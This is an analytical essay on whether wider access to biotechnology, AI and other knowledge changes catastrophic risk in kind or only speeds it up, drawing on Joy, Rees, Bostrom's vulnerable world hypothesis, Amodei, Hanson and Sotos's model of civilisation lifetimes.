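# Whether widespread access to knowledge and tools changes catastrophic risk in kind or only speeds it up

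## The question and how to tell a change in kind from a change in degree

Widespread access means that very many people can obtain, at low cost, a capability that only a few states or specialists once had. Most cases are harmless or welcome. Amateurs, for example, now buy satellite images and send off samples for genetic sequencing. But some capabilities could also be used to kill on a very large scale, and scientists, philosophers and security analysts have disagreed since at least 2000 about how their spread affects catastrophic risk (the chance of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or worse). Some think it creates a different kind of risk, while others think it makes the same dangers arrive sooner and somewhat larger.

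If the dangers are the old ones, governments can do more of what they already do, but if they are new in kind, governments may need institutions that do not exist yet. The answer also affects how freely scientists should publish information hazards, meaning true information whose spread creates a risk. It also affects how strong the case is for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

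### Where the question came from

The modern form of the question comes from Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that twenty-first-century technologies differed from twentieth-century weapons in what their makers needed. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals or small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

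Joy's other reason for alarm was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, whereas an engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply and get out of control. He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst disable a machine or take down a network. He expected it to do far more harm in the physical world. He described the danger as building up through small advances, each sensible in itself. Self-copying nanomachines are still hypothetical a quarter of a century on, and later writers have mostly taken up the biological part of his list.

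Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal at the time, brought the question to a wider public in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). The book put the odds that present civilisation survives the century at "no better than 50-50", as quoted in the South China Morning Post. A reviewer for The Independent called that figure eye-catching but "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair, since Rees was judging events with no track record.

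The reasoning behind the figure is more useful than the figure itself. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article from the weeks before the book came out, Rees (2003) suggested that ordinary citizens might come to command the destructive capacity that a handful of superpower leaders had held in the twentieth century. With millions of people holding that power, one person's irrationality or mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But Rees doubted that the world would ever reach that point, because so extreme a situation might be too unstable to arise, like a very tall house of cards. Long before then, millions of people would be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist outrages of his day. His article therefore describes both a sharp break and a long worsening, and he did not claim to know which would come.

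Since 2023 much of the debate has concerned AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expected advanced systems to raise the destructive capacity of both the most powerful actors and the general population. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and takes the title of his chapter on misuse from Joy's essay. He recalls that when Anthropic began to warn about biological risks from language models in 2023, sceptics replied that everything necessary was already on Google.

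### What spreads, and to whom

"Access" is a loose word, because at least three separate things can spread, and they do so at different speeds.

Written knowledge includes papers, manuals, designs and data such as genome sequences. Copying it costs almost nothing, and nobody can take the copies back once they circulate.

Tools and services do part of the work for the user. For example, a customer who orders DNA from a firm doesn't have to do the chemistry. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cost of gene synthesis has halved roughly every 15 months. It matters whether people rent a capability or own it, because a provider can refuse a customer, while someone who owns a laboratory instrument can use it without anyone's permission.

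Practical skill, or tacit knowledge, is what people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A bread recipe is easy to write down, but most bakers learned how dough feels when it needs another two minutes by working beside someone who already knew. This kind of skill spreads slowly, and a person with all the relevant papers and equipment can still fail without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the distinction between having information and having operational skill as one that has framed its field from the start, though it also cites an analysis that argues other assessments overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge.

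A tool can also do some of the work that used to require skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert panel's survey of the evidence, AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and in one study a model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting is part of laboratory skill, but so is carrying out a procedure by hand, and a troubleshooting score gives little information about that.

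Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do at a task with a tool than with what they had before. An AI model may add a lot for someone who had only a textbook but very little for someone who had a search engine and a helpful colleague, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines uplift studies as comparisons with a baseline, such as internet access alone. Uplift also varies from person to person, and the report treats it as an open question whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or mainly enable novices.

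The debate centres on *lone actors*, individuals or very small groups who act without the resources of a state or a large organisation. Joy and Amodei both use the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber. He was clever, patient and hard to catch, and his bombs killed three people over 17 years. A well-funded sect with its own laboratories does not count as a lone actor, even though it is not a state.

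How much harm anyone can do also depends on how well others can defend against it. The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing or limiting that harm. It varies by field and can shift. Amodei sees some hope that defence can keep up in computer security, but thinks it has a built-in disadvantage in biology, where an infectious agent spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised.

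An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it, see what people do with it or force a correction on those who hold copies, as a company can when it keeps a model on its own servers. In the terms used above, an open-weight release turns a service into a tool that people own.

### The two claims

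Those who see a difference in kind argue that mass killing by individuals has been rare because the ability to do it has been scarce. Only a few states and trained specialists had it, and nearly all of them had strong reasons not to use it. Amodei argues that a person able to release a plague today is probably a disciplined scientist with a promising career, and so is unlikely to want to. If everyone had the same ability, so would the few who want to kill on that scale, and on this view the protection that scarcity happened to provide would end.

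People who think wider access only speeds up catastrophic risk expect the same dangers to arrive sooner or more often, with the same bottlenecks and remedies. Bajema and Zarka (2025) take this view of AI and weapons of mass destruction in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. They spent a year on literature, interviews, a survey and a workshop with specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and concluded that AI had brought an evolution, not yet a revolution. A would-be attacker must still get materials, produce the weapon and deliver it, and most attackers keep to methods they know. An attack also requires both capability and intent, which have seldom coincided. Bajema and Zarka relied on expert judgement because there are so few historical cases. They grant that AI lowers some barriers for less skilled people.

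Bajema and Zarka wrote about the next five to ten years and qualified their claim with "yet", while Amodei's warning is about where a fast-moving technology is heading. Someone could therefore consistently accept acceleration for 2025 and a difference in kind for some later year. Neither label is enough to determine how worried to be. A familiar danger that comes thirty times as often counts as acceleration and could be dreadful, while a danger that is new in kind might be rare or easy to manage.

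A graph of how many people have access cannot show whether a change is one of kind or degree, because steady growth can produce either. The number of private cars in Britain, for example, rose year after year for decades, and a driver in 1930 had much the same sort of machine as a driver in 1910, only better. No single year marks the point at which motoring changed in kind. Yet the rules and habits that had worked for horses and carts did not work for a country full of fast machines driven by strangers. Parliament required drivers to hold licences from 1904, made third-party insurance compulsory under an act of 1930, and required new drivers to pass a test from 1935. The country ended up with a system for licensing, insuring and examining millions of people that had no counterpart in 1900.

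### Four tests

The literature has no agreed criterion for when wider access changes catastrophic risk in kind. This report uses its own four tests, described below, which draw on arguments that recur on both sides. A change that passes at least one test counts as a change in kind; otherwise it counts as acceleration.

*Actors.* A change passes this test only if people whom nobody can deter or bargain with gain capabilities that only states had. Another government acquiring nuclear weapons adds to the number of dangerous actors, but it has territory, a population and interests, so others can still deter it and bargain with it. A gunman with no wish to survive can't be deterred, but rifles were never limited to states. The extreme case is people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" in *The Vulnerable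 World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on whether some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation close to certain by default. The relevant evidence for this test is about who benefits from a tool, because greatly increasing what established experts can do would leave the set of dangerous actors much the same.

*Ceiling.* Here the question is the most harm that one such newcomer could do, and a change passes if that maximum reaches catastrophe. The typical attack is irrelevant. Cars fail this test plainly, since one reckless driver can kill several people and not several million. Joy's point about self-replication belongs here: the damage from bombs is limited by how many bombs the attacker has, while an agent that copies itself can do harm out of all proportion to the attacker's means. Writers set the bar at different heights. Bostrom counts an event as civilisational devastation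 if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A severe pandemic would fall well short of that and would still count as a catastrophe here. Rees's millions of people, each able to match the worst terrorist outrage of 2003, would not pass by either standard. (Bajema and Zarka use the phrase "raising the ceiling" differently, for help that AI gives to people who are already skilled.)

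*Threshold.* Let N be the number of people with access and R the expected number of catastrophes per decade. A change passes this test if, beyond some value of N, doubling N multiplies R by far more than two. If R is proportional to N, doubling N always doubles R, so there is no threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues assume proportionality. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they say that orders of magnitude more people with the skills would mean orders of magnitude more risk. On that assumption, an increase to 3 million people would make the risk a hundred times larger but would not pass the threshold test.

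Risk grows in proportion to the number of people with access only if the newcomers resemble those who already had it. If Amodei is right that today's experts are unusually unlikely to want mass death, the newcomers would be more dangerous on average, and risk would grow faster than access. If they are less skilled than the experts, it would grow more slowly. Limits on defence could also create a threshold. Health services that can contain one outbreak might fail against five at once, and Rees, in a contribution to the website Edge, feared a breakdown so sudden that it would overwhelm any government response.

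A change passes the *control* test if the measures that kept the risk low stop working. The main ones have been deterrence, secrecy and control of materials. Control of materials can do a lot to limit nuclear weapons because, as Bostrom notes, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, so inspectors have something to count and guard. Joy claimed that the new technologies would involve no such material. A measure that only needs more money or staff is still working, which is what we would expect from acceleration. Cars pass the control test, though they fail the ceiling test. Licences and insurance turned out to work tolerably well for cars, but they were new measures, and the test concerns only whether the old ones fail, not whether anyone can build new ones in time.

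## Conceptual arguments for a new kind of danger, and the replies

Much of the case for a difference in kind goes back to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than to particularly careful technology policy.

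Bostrom's main example is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version,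 many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins.

The people in this story are no worse than the people in real history. Their fate differs because of a physical fact that nobody chose and nobody in 1933 could have known.

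The hypothesis generalises from the story. It holds that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation, as before, means the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a comparable economic collapse. According to Bostrom, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of the population, and the Great Depression reduced world output by 15 per cent or less.

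Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. States have too little capacity for preventive policing to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has too little capacity for global governance to reliably solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many actors want things like money, status and comfort, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves.

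Widespread access matches what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His other types involve powerful states with an incentive to strike, very many people who each do slight damage, and inventions that destroy by accident. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it needs to be to qualify as type-1, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might well survive. If they could instead spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

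Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His scheme describes what a black ball would look like, but showing that any real technology resembles one requires further argument.

### A few people among very many

Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, an extortion plot, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want it and could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. Almost none of them have the means to act on that wish today, but some will as access widens.

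The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Bostrom points out that malicious hackers already have many of the same motives, including extortion, political ideology and curiosity, but he grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

People who study terrorism reply that those who want to kill seldom want to kill without limit. Fishman, who directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorist organisations, points out in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026) that many groups calibrate their violence carefully. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) offers part of the explanation, which is that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, and indiscriminate killing would drive those people away.

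This is good evidence about organisations that have a cause and a public. It is much weaker evidence about an isolated person with neither, or a sect that has cut itself off. So the reply lowers any sensible estimate of the residual, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. A residual of one in a billion would be eight people worldwide, and most of them would be too ill, poor or disorganised to try anything.

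The astronomer Ćirković has proposed shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. Bostrom doubts that this would help much, because he thinks the danger depends far more on what the technology can do than on how many people are willing to use it for mass destruction. He estimates that halving the residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. If a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he would treat a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone alive as roughly equally likely limits on how many that person could kill. Towards the top of that range, one attacker could destroy civilisation, so 4,000 would be as dangerous as 8,000. Halving the number helps only in the few cases where 8,000 attackers would destroy civilisation and 4,000 would not.

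### Skill and restraint

Amodei argues that the people who now have the ability to cause mass harm tend to be disciplined scientists with careers to lose, which is a reason to expect newcomers to be more dangerous. If skill and the wish to kill are negatively correlated, AI would break that correlation. A disturbed loner who rents a powerful system would gain the capability of a trained virologist without the virologist's reasons for restraint. Amodei is concerned more about interactive help over weeks or months, like technical support, than about any single dangerous fact.

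Evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated seems to contradict him. He answers that selection would produce this pattern, because the people who succeed at a difficult attack must be capable, whatever the correlation in the population at large. Crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a more serious reply, from biosecurity researchers who had read Amodei's essay or worked on the same problem. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that people who have the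 skills don't necessarily want to use them. If so many people could carry out an attack and don't, perhaps a lack of skill isn't what has kept attacks rare.

The numbers are too small to show that experts are unusually restrained. At today's rate, 25 years of American graduates come to about 250,000 people, most of whom never worked on anything relevant. If one person in a million wanted a massacre, the expected number among these graduates would be 0.25. There may have been one, since Amodei notes that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. The record fits equally well with the view that experts are like everyone else. Batalis herself notes that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether the barrier has been knowledge or something else.

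Amodei thinks the best objection is one that he has rarely seen anyone raise: a method can be available and still not appeal to the people who might use it. A biological attack could infect the attacker. It does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, it is hard to aim at a chosen target, and it would take months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack. Fishman reaches a similar conclusion from the study of terrorism. He expects non-state groups to use AI mostly for relatively simple attacks on chosen targets, and he thinks AI developers dwell too much on the sheer scale of possible violence. (He co-founded a firm that sells safety services to AI companies, and he declares the interest.)

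The claim that attackers prefer simple and reliable methods combines two reasons for avoiding a method. Some attackers avoid it because it is hard, and they lose that reason once a tool makes it easy. Others avoid it because it would kill the wrong people or would not look like victory, and they would still avoid it if it became easier. Only the second reason gives lasting reassurance, and nobody has measured how common it is.

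Fashions in violence complicate this. Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no technological change behind the shift. Killers seem to have copied one another. Few might therefore try biological weapons for many years after they became easy to make, or one notorious attack might inspire imitators within a week. Bostrom expects similar imitation in the "easy nukes" story, where the destruction of the first city gives everyone the idea. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and a few years.

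### Attackers with nothing to lose

Deterrence works by threatening retaliation or punishment, so the victim must be able to identify the attacker, and the attacker must have something the victim can take away. Two hostile governments usually meet both conditions. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because members of the apocalyptic residual would attack despite the punishment.

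A fair objection is that deterrence never held such people back. The hijackers of September 2001 intended to die. Societies have relied on keeping dangerous materials and skills from people like that and on catching plotters early. Wider access would not break a system for deterring suicidal individuals, because none exists. Where an attacker belongs to a movement with members, money and territory, threats can still deter the movement.

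The objection is right about individuals, but it leaves denying them the means as the only protection, and wider access weakens that protection. Wider access could also weaken deterrence between states. If only three states could have carried out an attack, investigators begin with three suspects, but if a million private people could also have done it, a state might hope to hide among them, and the threat of retaliation would deter it less.

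### Doing without accomplices

Large plots need many people, and any of them may refuse, talk or back out. Amodei applies this point to autocrats, who today need people to carry out their orders. There are limits to how cruel those people are willing to be, and an autocrat with powerful AI would not face those limits. The same reasoning applies to private plots. If software can do the planning, research and coordination, the plotter needs to recruit fewer people, which leaves the police with fewer potential informers.

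How much this matters depends on how unreliable accomplices are. If, to use invented figures, a plot needs five helpers and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing or informing, all five will cooperate about one time in three. Replacing them with machines that always comply would roughly triple the plotter's chances at that stage. That increase is serious, but by itself it makes a known danger more frequent rather than creating a new one.

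A tool that replaces a human accomplice removes a potential witness, but if the tool is rented, the company that provides it may become one. Companies that run AI models on their own servers can watch for dangerous requests, and Amodei's company uses a second program to detect and block those that concern biological weapons. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for DNA synthesis, in which a few closely monitored firms would sell it as a service and nobody would be free to buy a machine. No provider can watch how people use a tool they own, which is partly why Fishman expects terrorists to favour open-weight models.

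Some human help is also hard to replace. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats knowledge as one of several barriers and predicts that material and organisational obstacles will still matter after AI has lowered the knowledge barrier. Even with excellent advice, a lone plotter has to do all the physical work and get supplies from people who may ask questions.

### Knowledge that nobody can recall

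In "easy nukes", the secret would survive even the collapse of civilisation, because people would remember it or physicists would rediscover it once they had laboratories again. Bostrom therefore regards censorship as at best a stopgap, since someone else can make the same discovery. The same problem arises faster with software. Most biological design tools, which are AI models that propose or predict proteins, genomes and other biological structures, are open source, so nobody can withdraw the capabilities they already provide. Transformer reports that RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British one, found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available.

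Knowledge that can't be taken back is dangerous only if a lack of knowledge was what prevented people from doing harm. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb against the wishes of the American government. No one could take the article back, but private groups still lacked the nuclear material, and as far as anyone knows, none has ever possessed a nuclear weapon of any kind.

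A broader reply is that useful knowledge cannot be recalled either. A population with more trained biologists has more people who can make tests, vaccines and treatments. Openness lets more researchers look for countermeasures. A richer society can pay for hospitals and detectives, and the police get better tools along with everyone else. Bostrom's own framework allows for this, because vulnerabilities can close as well as open. One closes when a protective technology makes it practical to stop the harm. He also thinks that states' capacity to monitor their citizens is growing faster, at least in the physical world, than any capacity for global governance.

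This reply works best where a defence is as easy to copy as an attack. A software patch can reach millions of computers within a day, but defence against disease takes longer to organise. Amodei hopes that early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines could shift the balance towards defenders, and he would like AI to speed the work, but he expects limited results for now. Bostrom suspects there may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions. So the spread of knowledge favours neither side in general. It can help attackers for the ten years before a defence exists and defenders afterwards, and those ten years would be long enough for a catastrophe.

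### One success

Amodei writes of the wish to kill as many people as possible that "even if this motive is extremely rare, it only has to materialize once." Bostrom likewise describes vulnerabilities in which a single empowered person anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On this view, a defence that stops 999 out of 1,000 attackers has failed, so the problem differs from ordinary crime, where that rate would be a great success.

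That is true only if one attack can become a catastrophe. In "easy nukes", one bomber destroys one city, and civilisation falls because hundreds of others do the same. For one attack to be enough, it must release something that copies itself, as Joy feared, such as a contagious disease, and the disease must spread faster than any response can contain it. The argument therefore depends on biology, at least among the technologies that people can now describe in any detail.

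The economist Robin Hanson raised a more general difficulty in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post with nearly the same title as Bostrom's paper. He borrowed the lawyers' maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and warned against basing policy arguments on very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes. Some of these scenarios suggest more government and others less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. A permanent world tyranny would also have to arise only once. Amodei also warns that an overreaction to terrorism could end in an autocratic surveillance state.

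### Whether the trend exists, and what the cure would cost

Hanson was also unconvinced by warnings from people in the technology world that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computers. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that an individual working alone could kill no more people than one living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

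This is a real gap in the case for a new kind of danger, and a later section covers the historical record. But one would also expect a flat trend before a threshold is crossed. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a 1932 chart of the killing power of private actors would have shown nothing alarming. Sandberg's remark about support teams slightly helps the case for a new kind of danger. If the most destructive weapons have stayed out of private hands because they take a large organisation to run, a tool that does the organisation's work would remove that barrier. Hanson's complaint does shift the burden of proof to those who expect a break with the past. They have to show which barrier is about to fall, because they can't rely on a trend as evidence.

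Bostrom thinks the only general remedy for type-1 vulnerabilities is preventive policing effective enough to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings, and officers would examine anything suspicious. At about 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that it would take many years to build, while a disaster might come with only days of warning, so a society that waited for clear evidence could be too late.

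Bostrom did not recommend building it, and he said his paper would cover almost none of the drawbacks, which he considered well known. Hanson objected that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for unfamiliar harms. He also feared that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the official response to early worries about nanotechnology, and he would rather improve the quality of government first. Readers have often overstated what Bostrom asked for. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, stressed that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use could start a pandemic that would kill billions.

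If Hanson is right about surveillance, people would have strong reason to look for another solution, but that would not change whether the danger is new in kind. Bostrom's shorter list of partial measures is more relevant to that question. It includes background checks for people in certain laboratories, closer tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These measures extend what governments already do with explosives and medicines. If they proved sufficient, that would support the view that wider access only speeds up existing risks.

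### States and organised groups

The focus on lone attackers may itself be a mistake. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box of test tubes to a building beside the White House to show officials what a chatbot had helped him to plan. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that governments and AI companies have since focused on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Hersman and Nelson say that, as a result, too little study goes to states and terrorist groups, and to chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Each of these weapons involves different technical steps, so testing whether an AI model helps with a pandemic virus does not show whether it helps with the others. They also think that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing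 for a biological one, so neglecting chemical cases could mean missing a warning.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer also worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with AI. Amodei concentrates on small actors in his chapter on destruction and on states in the next chapter, on seizing power. He argues that where destruction is much easier than defence, an actor doesn't need to be strong, so the main worry is the most numerous actors. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most worrying.

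That answer depends on the tools being good enough for many people to use. If they mainly help people who are already capable, states and skilled groups become more dangerous but the set of dangerous actors stays about the same, which would be acceleration. Some organisations fall between governments and loners. They have money, patience and trained members, want no territory and care little what the public thinks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was one. Deterrence does not work well on such groups, and they need much less help than a novice does. A moderate improvement in tools could therefore bring a catastrophic weapon within their reach years before it helped a loner, and the focus that Hersman and Nelson criticise would miss this.

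### Which arguments would pass which tests

The table takes each argument at its word and asks which of the four tests it would pass if its main premise held.

| Argument | Main premise | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A few people among very many want mass destruction | They gain a capability that only states had | Actors |
| Easy tools separate skill from restraint | Newcomers are far more likely than today's experts to want mass death | Threshold, for a time |
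| Deterrence fails | The attackers have nothing to lose, or can hide among many suspects | Control; also actors, if the capability belonged only to states |
| Tools replace accomplices | Police depended on informers, and no provider can watch the tool's user | Control |
| Nobody can recall released knowledge | Secrecy was the main protection | Control |
| One success is enough | A single attack can spread into a catastrophe | Ceiling |

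The actors test is harder to pass in biology than it looks. An estimate in the previous section suggests that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. If that estimate is right, states lost their monopoly on this ability some time ago, and extending it to novices would add many people to a group that already includes private individuals. The case for a change in kind would then depend mostly on the argument about skill and restraint.

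That argument passes the threshold test only around the point where the link breaks. Suppose that one expert in ten million wants mass death and one newcomer in a million does. Going from 30,000 experts to 60,000 people, half of them newcomers, multiplies the expected number of willing people by eleven. The next doubling multiplies it by less than three, and later ones by little more than two. After that single jump, risk grows roughly in step with access. But if, as Bostrom estimates, halving the number of willing people removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk of devastation, then doubling it should add only a modest amount as well. A particular technology may have a sharp threshold, but for someone who doesn't know where it lies, the estimated risk would rise gradually throughout.

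Three of the arguments would pass the control test. This is the easiest way to establish a difference in kind, but also the least frightening, because old controls can fail on a technology that could never kill more than a few hundred people. Only the argument from one success concerns the ceiling, and its premise is a claim about biology and public health that reasoning about motives cannot settle. The other five arguments are about who can attack and what might stop them. They describe a catastrophe only if that premise is true or if, as in "easy nukes", very many smaller attacks succeed at about the same time.

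## Formal models of many actors and many steps

Arguments about motive and skill don't show how fast the risk grows as access widens. Building a formal model means stating how many people have a capability, how likely each is to use it and how many steps must succeed, and anyone can then check the calculations. The models below have quite different purposes, from explaining why we have detected no alien civilizations to deciding whether to fund science. None was designed to distinguish a change in kind from a change in degree, but their formulas can be used for that.

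### Many people who could each end civilisation

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy full of planets, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, the mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) tried to explain this by arguing that any species that reaches the space age also learns to re-engineer its own biology, and that it destroys itself when one of its members designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

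The physician John Sotos built a more general model of this idea in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). The model has E entities, which may be people, groups or governments. Each can end civilisation on its own and has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. The entities act independently, the first attempt always succeeds, and E and P stay constant.

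The chance that one entity holds back for a year is 1 − P. For all E of them to hold back for y years, that has to happen E × y times in a row, so the chance that civilisation survives is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting C(y) to one half gives the median survival time. When P is small, it comes to about 0.7/(E × P) years.

Suppose that P is one in a million. Sotos puts today's E at about two, meaning the leaders of the United States and Russia, which gives a median of about 350,000 years. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculates the median for molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation. It is 231 years if there are 3,000 of them and 23 years if there are 30,000. With 180,000, it is just under four years.

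By the threshold test, the drop from 350,000 years to four is only acceleration, by a factor of 90,000. The formula has no threshold, since the expected number of triggers per decade, 10 × E × P, is proportional to E. The model passes the actors and ceiling tests, but only because Sotos assumes that private individuals can end civilisation.

He also argues that planners should consider times much shorter than the median. The accumulated risk reaches 1 per cent in about a seventieth of the median time. For 10,000 capable people with P at one in ten million, that is ten years, which is short compared with the time it has taken to develop many vaccines. These times shorten further if E, the number of capable people, grows. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the median for 3,000 biologists falls from 231 years to about 86.

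The figure of 180,000 comes from Sotos's search of PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. After he removed letters, news and similar items, 585,004 articles remained, with about 1.56 million author names. Of these names, 179,765 appeared on five or more articles. He calls this a maximum, since some people publish under more than one name. He treats these authors as a pool from which a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000, but he does not claim that they can end civilisation.

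Even as a reservoir, authorship is a loose proxy. E should count only people who have the entire capability, from obtaining a weapon to delivering it. A scientific paper may list a statistician, a clinician who recruited patients and a student who ran one part of the experiment, and possibly none of them could do the others' work. As a crude check, if 180,000 people had had the capability since the start of 2016, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it, civilisation would have had about one chance in seven of lasting until now. So either far fewer people have the capability or P is much lower than one in a million.

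Nobody has measured P, the chance per year that a person who knows how to collapse civilisation does so. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low. With 180,000 such people, the median time to collapse would be four years at that value and nearly 3,900 years at one in a billion.

A constant P also means that each person has the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independent of earlier years. If the wish for mass death is instead a lasting trait of a few people, as in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the result changes a lot. Suppose that one person in a million has the wish and acts on it as soon as possible, and that nobody else ever would. A group of 180,000 has about a one in six chance of containing such a person. If it doesn't, the danger comes only from newcomers. If a twentieth of the group retires and is replaced each year, the overall median survival time is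 about 57 years.

Sotos writes that if P varied around some average, survival times would only get shorter, so his figures are a best case for any given average. That is true if P differs from person to person, but not if everyone has the same P and we don't know what it is. If there are 30,000 capable people and P is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a billion, putting the average of the two into the formula gives civilisation about one chance in three million of surviving a century. Calculating the chance of survival for each value and then averaging gives about one in two, because civilisation is almost certainly safe at the lower value. Most of our uncertainty about P seems to be about a value that everyone shares, so using a single best guess makes the outlook seem much more certain than it is.

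The assumption that attackers act independently matters less in this model than one might expect. If attackers imitate one another, their attacks will come in clusters, but the first attack ends everything. Clustering would matter a great deal where a catastrophe requires several attacks at once, as in "easy nukes".

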